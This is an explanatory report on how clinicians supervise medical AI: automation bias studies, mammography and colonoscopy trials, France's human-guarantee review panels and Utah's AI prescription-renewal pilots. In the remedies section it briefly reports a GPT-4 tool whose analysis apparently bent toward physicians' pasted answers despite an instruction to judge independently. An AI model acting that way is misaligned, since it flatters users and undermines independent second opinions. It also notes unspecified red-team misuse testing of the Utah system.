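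The results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument and 25% to 31% of the time with the single diagnosis. The step-by-step answers were also correct more often (80% against 75%). Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format's advantage was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured that format, so it may help in another way, such as by persuading radiologists to accept right answers.

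Radiologists did worst with the list of five suggestions. They followed the first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. According to a review by Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), earlier researchers had recommended lists to keep clinicians alert. This result counts against that idea.

Two other studies found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading answer from a model did no better after reading its full reasoning, though the estimate is very imprecise.

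One likely reason is that reading an explanation carefully takes work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with a combined 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan in seconds, but a physician may have to work through the whole case again to check an argument for a rare diagnosis.

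### Teams compared with people or AI alone

Most of these experiments compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, also compared teams of people and AI with AI working alone. They used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI, in medicine and many other fields. The teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that included AI working alone, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

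In an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, the loss came from teams in which the AI was stronger than the human. Those teams lost 0.54 relative to the better partner, while teams in which the human was stronger gained 0.46 (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). People who know more than the software can apparently tell when to ignore it, but those who know less often overrule it when it is right.

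These averages are a weak guide to any one clinical task because results varied enormously between experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Evidence from cancer imaging is closer to clinical practice but doesn't compare clinicians using AI with AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies and found that clinicians had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 82% without AI, compared with 79% and 87% with it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

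### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from routine care comes from Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and supported them in detecting cancers.

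The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the detection rates that Sánchez gives for the same trial.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
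| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the number of readings that radiologists had to do by 44%. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher with AI than without it, and the result narrowly met that limit. The best estimate was that the rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher.

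Sensitivity here means the share of cancers that were found at screening rather than appearing afterwards as interval cancers. In this trial it rose mostly because screening with AI found more cancers (1.4 more per 1,000 women), and less because fewer appeared afterwards (0.21 fewer per 1,000 women). Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later screening round. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

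The results also describe the radiologists and the software together, so they don't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. The software might have missed very few cancers, or the radiologists might have found most of those it missed. Although the difference hardly matters to a woman deciding whether to attend screening, it matters a lot to a hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch errors caused by a faulty update.

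### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the difference. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most in bounded tasks, where the software points to something the clinician can easily check. Colonoscopy fits this account. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marks possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. GPT-4 did not help with open-ended diagnosis, which is harder to check. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly, and it can't fully explain the difference, since the Nottingham readers also struggled with a bounded task.

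The workflow also differed. In the experiments, one clinician usually saw one AI output and had no colleague to consult. In Sweden, the software helped decide how much human attention each mammogram received, and two radiologists still read some of them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did better when they divided the work, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't establish cause.

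Feedback may also affect how well clinicians catch AI errors. Screening radiologists get biopsy results to learn from, whereas participants in an experiment see a few cases and have little chance to learn from them. None of these experiments varied feedback, so its effect is unknown.

The quality of the model probably matters most. The mammogram experiment used wrong suggestions in 30% of its test cases, and the trial in Pakistan used them in half. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased one removed 11.3, so as a rough estimate, the errors cancel the benefit when about 20% of cases trigger the bias. A good model may stay well below this rate for years and then exceed it after a change in patients or software. Clinicians who have come to trust the model would have trouble noticing.

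Research design could also make AI look safer than it is. Sánchez observes that trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but rarely large enough to detect harm, so weak evidence of harm doesn't show that a system is safe.

### Loss of skill after routine use

Clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres started using detection software in routine care. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

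The size of the drop is worrying, but the study was not randomised and other causes could explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients they examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for some patient characteristics, including age and sex. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss would last.

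Sánchez's search found no other direct study of skill loss. If skill loss is real, it makes switching off a faulty system riskier. It would also distort later comparisons, because AI looks more useful when clinicians have become worse at working without it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One possible remedy is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI output. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of this approach failed in an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatric patients.

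In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of a case either before or after working through it themselves. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored before they had seen any AI output.

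This counts against judging first as a way to raise average accuracy, but it is weak evidence on whether judging first helps clinicians catch errors, because the model was very good at these cases (the paper gives its score when working alone as both 87% and 90%) and the researchers inserted no errors. Judging first could slightly lower accuracy when the AI is right and still protect patients when it is wrong. Physicians who judged first also pasted their answers into the system, and the model's analysis then seemed to be biased towards those answers, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the clinician's answer out of the model's input until the model has finished.

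Asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's output has other benefits. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who imagined themselves as patients distrusted diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had made an independent assessment before consulting it. If the first judgement is recorded, the hospital can also see when the AI changed a clinician's mind and whether the change was for the better.

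Displaying the system's uncertainty has more direct support. Dratsch suggested in an article from the Radiological Society of North America that software should show the probability of each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version on 72 physicians with AI training. All received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

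The result is promising, but it may not carry over to ordinary errors. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and three other models could probably spot many of them. Real mistakes are often common to several models, in which case the traffic light might be green. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

Training alone has not prevented automation bias. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours on the subject and still followed bad advice. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. People may also find it hard to notice the bias in themselves. Janhonen and colleagues describe a study that linked nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using AI to its misleading influence. In interviews, the clinicians denied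 that it had misled them. The researchers reported fewer errors when they suppressed the AI output, but this requires some way of knowing when to hide it.

A hospital could measure how well its clinicians catch AI errors by planting test cases with known errors among the real ones. The experiments above did this with volunteers, but none did it in live clinical work, where staff would have to keep false results out of patients' records. A small number of test cases also gives an imprecise estimate. If a department plants 20 errors and its clinicians catch 14, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. To narrow that range, a small hospital would need to run test cases for years or pool its results with other hospitals.

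Overrides are relatively easy to audit because the software can log every case in which a clinician departs from its output. Sánchez proposes tracking override rates and regularly testing clinicians without AI, but says both ideas still need validation. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs will override about 6% of all outputs. A clinician who catches only 20% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs will have about the same override rate, but will miss 40 errors instead of 20. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to use biopsies, later scans or patients' outcomes to find out which outputs were wrong, including those that nobody questioned.

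## How have panels of clinicians and patients supervised medical AI in France?

Several panels in France have looked for AI errors that nobody noticed at the time. A human guarantee college (*collège de garantie humaine*) takes a sample of finished cases and compares the software's output with what clinicians conclude on their own. The human guarantee is the broader principle that people should supervise an AI system at chosen points during its development and clinical use. French law does not require these colleges, and the available accounts of the panels include very few results.

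### Origins of the human guarantee

The idea began with a thriller by David Gruson, a health lawyer and former hospital director, in which an AI system produces vaccines during an epidemic. Gruson decided that readers wouldn't believe the story unless a person supervised the machine. People who read the book before publication told him that the idea could be useful in law, as Allouche (2021) recounts in *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*.

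In 2017 Gruson founded Ethik-IA, a group of academics that promoted the principle. The group worried that heavy French regulation would lead hospitals to import software built under weaker foreign laws. It also worried that a doctor might stop questioning a tool that drew on 500,000 earlier cases, that patients might consent to whatever it proposed, and that people with unusual needs might lose out to the statistical majority. Ethik-IA therefore proposed a duty to tell patients in advance about the use of AI in their care and a duty to supervise the software during both design and real use.

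The national ethics committee (CCNE) took up the proposal in its opinion 129 of September 2018, after Gruson co-led its working group on the subject. The committee wanted human supervision of every use of digital technology in health care, and wanted anyone, at any time, to be able to reach a person who could give them all the information about their care. In its opinion 130 of May 2019, it asked for checks on the quality of the data, whether the method suited the question, and the algorithm's accuracy on independent data.

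The World Health Organization (WHO) included the principle in its June 2021 guidance, under the name "human warranty". Gruson described the guidance at a dental conference in October 2022, and UFSBD published the proceedings as *Prévention bucco-dentaire et handicap, la e-santé un véritable atout !* (2023). He said that WHO recommends supervising the software at critical points, which professionals and patient representatives should choose together, because having a dentist watch every step would be counterproductive. ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a reissue of the guidance, lists Gruson as an observer of WHO's expert group. Since he took part in the work of both bodies, their support is weaker evidence for the idea than two independent endorsements would be.

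### What French law requires

In September 2019, a committee of the Assemblée nationale (2019), the lower house of parliament, heard Gruson on the first French bioethics bill to cover AI. The bill became the law of 2 August 2021. Its Article 17 created Article L.4001-3 of the public health code, which has four parts, available in English in French Business Law's *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*:

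- A clinician who decides to use a medical device with an algorithm that learned from massive data must make sure that someone has informed the patient. Where appropriate, the patient must also learn what interpretation resulted. The duty covers prevention, diagnosis and treatment.
- The clinicians concerned must know that the device is in use, and must have access to the patient data it used and the results it produced.
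- The algorithm's designers must make sure that its operation is explainable to users.
- The health minister must issue an order that specifies the types of device and their conditions of use. The minister first consults the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), which assesses health products, and the data protection authority (CNIL).

The words "human guarantee" appear nowhere in the article. Allouche compared four drafts of it, and several stronger duties in them, or in the ethics committee's proposal, are missing from the final law:

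| Proposal or draft | What it would have required | What the final law has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee, 2018 | Supervision of all digital tools; a right to reach a person | Neither |
| National Assembly, October 2019 | A clinician's involvement in adjusting the algorithm for a patient; a record of its actions and data | Access to the patient's data and results |
| Senate, February 2020 | An intelligible explanation to the patient beforehand; no medical decision based on an algorithm alone | A duty to make sure the patient has been told |
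| Senate, February 2021 | An explicit human guarantee, with the manufacturer responsible for applying it | A duty to make the algorithm explainable |

The record of the algorithm's actions would have been especially useful for investigating errors. The Senate removed it, *Amendement no 1469* (Berta, 2020) restored it, and it later disappeared again. The same amendment required clinicians to make sure that patients knew "beforehand". The final text omits this word, although an Assemblée nationale amendment resembling the final article described a duty to inform patients before use.

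That amendment also limited the article to medical devices, for legal certainty. The article therefore does not require patients to be informed about a note-drafting assistant that does not count as a device.

Gruson, in *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé*, accepts that Article 17 doesn't use the phrase "human guarantee" and that lawmakers defined supervision less precisely than the duty to inform. He still argues that the article obliges users and designers to supervise AI in real use. Cécile Théard-Jallu, a lawyer interviewed in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, also sees the human guarantee as part of the law. The wording gives this reading only limited support. Access to data and explanations helps a clinician who wants to check a case, but Article 17 doesn't oblige anyone to review cases after deployment, count errors, involve patients or correct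 the software. Its main requirement for developers concerns explanations, which have done little to help clinicians catch errors in most experiments.

The ethics committee returned to the subject in November 2022, together with the national committee on digital ethics. CCNE and CNPEN's *Medical Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls for human control of every AI system used in diagnosis. The two committees chose the term "human control" after much hesitation, which they took as proof that the concept was not yet firmly established. They also described an existing failure of control, in which some hospitals were archiving scans labelled by AI software before a radiologist had validated the labels. Their recommendations included clinical trials to weigh benefits and risks, as for medicines.

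Reimbursement might give developers another reason to adopt the human guarantee. In October 2020, HAS added the guarantee to the self-assessment grid for AI devices whose makers want the health insurance system to cover them. But CCNE and CNPEN point out that HAS evaluates only devices that the system reimburses for patients, which excludes almost all the algorithms that professionals use.

### How a college works

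Gruson's original plan, which he put forward during parliament's preparatory inquiry, was for each college to review several dozen patient files every two or three months. The files could come from one hospital or a wider area. The dental college is the best-documented example, and its procedure had roughly six steps:

1. **Appoint the members.** According to CCNE and CNPEN, a college brings together the algorithm's designers, representatives of health professionals and representatives of patients. In the dental college, UFSBD, a French association for oral health, appointed dentists as reviewers, and the developer joined the discussions. Gruson's account of the reviews does not mention any patients.
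2. **Draw the sample.** The organisers randomly select files that the software has already processed.
3. **Hide the output.** They remove traces of the AI system's involvement from the files.
4. **Review the files.** The dentists record their findings on a standard form.
5. **Compare.** The college looks for differences between the dentists' conclusions and the software's.
6. **Respond.** The members discuss the differences with the developer, who may correct the algorithm. They may also propose more training for the staff who use it.

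This design has two advantages over ordinary clinician review. The reviewers can't defer to the AI output because they don't see it, and a random sample includes files in which the software found nothing, so the college can notice missed disease as well as false alarms.

The last two steps are much less well defined. Gruson does not explain who decides which side was right, how large a difference must be before the developer has to act, or how soon it must act. He praised the developer for agreeing to this transparency, which suggests that its cooperation was voluntary. The comparison also cannot catch a problem that both the software and the dentist overlook in an image, because the college counts this as agreement.

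### The dental pilot

UFSBD devised the software, Oralien, with the company DentalMonitoring for people in care homes and disability services. Staff scan a resident's mouth with a smartphone about every six months and answer a short questionnaire. An algorithm looks for signs of disease, and the home receives recommendations on hygiene, diet or a visit to the dentist.

By October 2022, the college had completed five rounds of review. Gruson described the results as very reassuring and said that discussions about side issues had led to corrections. His only example involved Viscogel, a soft lining material for dentures. He did not give the number of files, the rate of agreement, or details of the developer's changes, so it is unclear whether the software made few mistakes or the college missed them.

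UFSBD's president, Benoît Perrier, also concluded from the reviews that the software recommended the right amount of care, while dentists who meet patients face to face sometimes recommend too much. He may be right, but a disagreement between a dentist and an algorithm can't establish this. Testing it would require examining the patients or following them up.

The French state's health innovation fund paid for a trial of Oralien in homes for older people, on terms set out in a health ministry order, *Arrêté du 16 février 2024*. The fund first allocated €1,231,534 for 48 homes, then reduced the amount to €418,041. The money covered scans, the checking of results, staff training and project costs. The budget has no line for the college, and Gruson's account does not name anyone who paid for it.

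According to the same order, dentists employed by DentalMonitoring checked each AI analysis before the homes received it. Gruson does not specify whether the college compared its findings with the raw output or with the version these dentists had approved. If the college used the approved version, high agreement could reflect the dentists' work more than the software's.

The trial could have produced better evidence, but its proposed measures do not include the algorithm's accuracy. They include the numbers of scans and staff trained, and residents' quality of life, falls and hospital admissions. The order also places the product in Class I, the lowest-risk class, whose products need no outside assessment. A product that stays in this class would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices, although Gruson told the conference that the Act classed health AI as high-risk.

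### Other pilots and the AP-HP certificate

Gruson counted eleven pilots by October 2022, including the dental one. French Healthcare's *The Digital Medical Hub of the AP-HP and Ethik IA launch…* (2023) lists radiology, ophthalmology, genomics and the monitoring of drug side effects among the pilots' fields. It doesn't name the products or funders, or report the findings or the number of meetings or cases.

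Another college was planned for Saint-Joseph hospital, to cover AI in its emergency department, pharmacy and radiology service. This would have been an important change because the hospital would have examined the tools it used, instead of a developer examining its own product. Gruson described the college only as a project, so it doesn't show that a hospital can run one successfully.

On 1 February 2023, Ethik-IA and the Digital Medical Hub, a spin-off of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), launched a certificate for the human guarantee of AI. It was meant to cover innovations the hub was developing within AP-HP and serve as a reference for other hospitals. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) calls it the first scheme of its kind and describes panels of suppliers, users and patient representatives who review files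 afterwards.

Gruson did not expect the certificate to be a heavy burden. He told French Healthcare that most French organisations already had some form of oversight, but needed to strengthen it and document it for a regulator to audit. An auditor can confirm from such documents that a panel met, but not necessarily that it found errors. Neither article gives a pass mark, a minimum number of cases, a price or a list of certified products, and both were published too early to report results.

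### Can a college detect rare errors?

A college that reviews several dozen files can find common errors but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose it reviews 40 random files per round and recognises every error it sees. If the software is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* files is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Software's error rate | Chance of finding an error in one round (40 files) | Chance in five rounds (200 files) |
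|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% |

The college would need to review about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. At 40 files every two or three months, this would take between 12 and 19 years. A round without any errors is weak reassurance, since the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Small samples also make it hard to detect a rise in errors after an update. If an update doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, the expected number of errors in 40 files rises from two to four. By chance alone, the college would see two or fewer in more than one round in five. It would often miss the change in the first round, and by the second the updated software would have been in use for months.

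A college could find more errors by choosing difficult cases, such as patients from groups with little training data or cases in which the clinician rejected the output. These cases would not represent ordinary use, so the college would need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Automated monitoring can cover far more cases, but someone still has to work out why a warning occurred. A panel that includes clinicians and patients may be better suited to this than to searching for rare errors.

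### Independence and cost

The developer is a useful participant because it knows how the software works and can correct it, but it also has a commercial interest in a good result. In the dental pilot, the other organisers weren't fully independent either. UFSBD had helped create Oralien and written its diagnostic criteria, and it then appointed the dentists who reviewed the results. Ethik-IA, which designed the method with UFSBD, had become a company in 2019 to put its approach into practice. None of this shows that the reviewers were biased, but there are no published figures that outsiders could use to check their conclusions.

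One solution would be to keep the developer out of the sampling and the first assessment, and invite it only to discuss the differences. The hospital or a public body could appoint and pay the reviewers. The college could publish the number of files, the number and type of disagreements, and what the developer did about each one. This need not breach patient confidentiality, since the figures can be published without identifying anyone.

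The accounts of the colleges don't include their costs, but the reviewers' time can be estimated. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of 40 files, one round takes about 13 hours. Six rounds a year would take 80 hours per product, so a hospital with 20 AI products would need about 1,600 hours, roughly one full-time post, before counting meetings and file preparation. Gruson did not expect organisations to repeat the full dental procedure for every product. Hospitals that use the same product could share a college, which would divide the work and provide a larger sample, but the college would still need to report each hospital's errors separately.

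## When can a clinician's review be reduced or removed?

A few clinical AI systems already act without a clinician checking each case. They have narrow tasks, such as screening for one eye disease or reporting chest X-rays that look normal, and they pass the cases they can't handle to a person. In January 2026 Utah began testing whether AI could renew prescriptions in the same way, but seven months later physicians were still approving every renewal.

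### Eye screening and normal X-rays

The best-known autonomous system is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, through the De Novo route, for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in twelve months, and no eye doctor has to read the images first.

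*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. The developer tested the software without human review before selling it, so there was no review to phase out. The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87%) and had a specificity of about 91%.

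Missing one patient in eight should be weighed against the many patients with diabetes who never have the eye examination they need. In a randomised trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, all the young people offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an examination. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, has said it carries malpractice insurance for the system.

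Software that reports normal scans without a radiologist faces a harder comparison, because a radiologist would otherwise read them. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality. Oxipit described introducing it gradually at each hospital, first testing it on old images, then supervising its reports, and then letting it report autonomously. EU device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability.

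In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, using X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. At that sensitivity, it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 8% of the total workload. It would also have reported the ten abnormal X-rays it missed as normal, so about one in thirteen of its autonomous reports would have been wrong. Only one of those ten X-rays showed a critical finding.

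### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. It used this power for Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows Doctronic's software to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

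A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests. It sends suitable renewals to a pharmacy and passes the rest to a physician licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter requested a normally eligible drug that they had recently refilled, and the site refused and offered a video call with a doctor.

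Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes higher-risk medicines and those that need regular laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list of about 190 drugs includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

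According to the same page, companies in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the company has malpractice cover. The October agreement doesn't mention such insurance, though it requires Doctronic to protect the state against claims.

Utah's position on the physicians is less consistent. Every renewal carries a physician's name, and the state's FAQ describes these physicians as responsible and their licensing standards as "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who merely relies on the software as the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue, but the promise removes one of the usual reasons for a physician to check a renewal carefully before it is issued under their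 name.

### From full review to a sample

Utah has since approved other pilots, and those that involve prescribing follow a similar pattern. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health goes further by issuing first prescriptions for mild acne, but only for creams and other topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

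| Stage | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

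In the first stage, review protects patients directly, because a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the physician may find the mistake after the patient has started the pills, but can still phone the patient. In the third, review is mainly a way to estimate how often the system goes wrong. In all three stages, the software is supposed to send uncertain cases to a person. For example, Legion's software must hand over any patient who mentions suicidal thoughts, is pregnant or shows signs of mania.

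Under some proposals for staged autonomy, physicians would eventually review only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. This would save the most time, but it depends on the software accurately flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. Nobody would see errors in the unflagged cases, so physicians would still need to review a random sample of those cases.

The agreement rate required to move to the next stage also matters. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set Legion's at more than 98% in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's signed agreement lists the measures but sets no numbers for them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second stage as a check of 10% of cases, which conflicts with the signed terms and would be far weaker.

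Even Legion's thresholds can't rule out rare harms. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that none will occur in the first 250 and a 29% chance of none in the first 1,250. At that rate, if the company then handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians check 10% of them, the physicians will come across such a mistake about once every ten months, by which time about ten patients will have received a dangerous renewal. Reports from patients and pharmacists may reveal the problem sooner.

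The least developed part of the scheme is the return to full review. According to the state's FAQ, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The office can also change or end a pilot at any time. Doctronic's agreement does not automatically restore physician approval after a serious injury, a rise in disagreements or a software update.

The last omission matters because Doctronic expects the software to change. Its proposal includes regular updates and feeding clinical outcomes back into training. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. A version tuned this way would differ from the one physicians had checked, specifically in the cases that the old version had referred to a physician. A stricter agreement would return the affected drug group to full review after any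 update that changed which renewals the software approves.

### Results of the first phase

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its software and physicians disagreed. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

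The state published fuller results after five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the handovers overcautious.

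Fierce Healthcare reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. Both figures are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

That may reflect the threshold as much as the software. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, even perfect software could fail a 98% agreement test. Automation bias can also inflate agreement, but a blind review like the French dental college's would avoid that bias.

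Physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the software and the reviewer could both approve the wrong drug and count it as a success. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. Its slides for the board later listed better access to records as a planned improvement.

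All of these results come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The results are for software under full human review. The initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

### Would patients be safer without the reviewer?

The main reason to remove review is that clinicians are scarce. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke. Doctors also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so it is fairer to compare the software with a hurried renewal than with a full consultation. As long as a physician must approve every case, the software can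 save only part of the physician's time.

Reviewers can also add errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. In 1,000 cases they fix six of the ten errors, so review reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly override fewer than six of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.6%.

Utah's physicians may well exceed this limit. They questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, and a second physician approved about two-thirds of those. If the second physician was right, the first had wrongly questioned about 6% of renewals, ten times the limit. But an unnecessary blood test is usually only a nuisance, while a dangerous renewal can put someone in hospital. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, review is worthwhile as long as a dangerous renewal is more than about ten times as harmful as needlessly questioning a safe one. That seems likely for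 a blood thinner and much less likely for an allergy pill, which is a good argument for setting the level of review drug by drug.

The strongest opposition came from Utah's medical board, where 11 of the 14 members signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment of doses, side effects and interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. Officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This answered the request for an immediate suspension but not the objection to later stages of the pilot. The board and the state have since formed a joint working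 group.

Loss of skill is another concern. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that it can happen within months, although the evidence is weak and nobody has tested for it in prescribing. Physicians who see only difficult renewals might lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, which would make it harder to return to full review.

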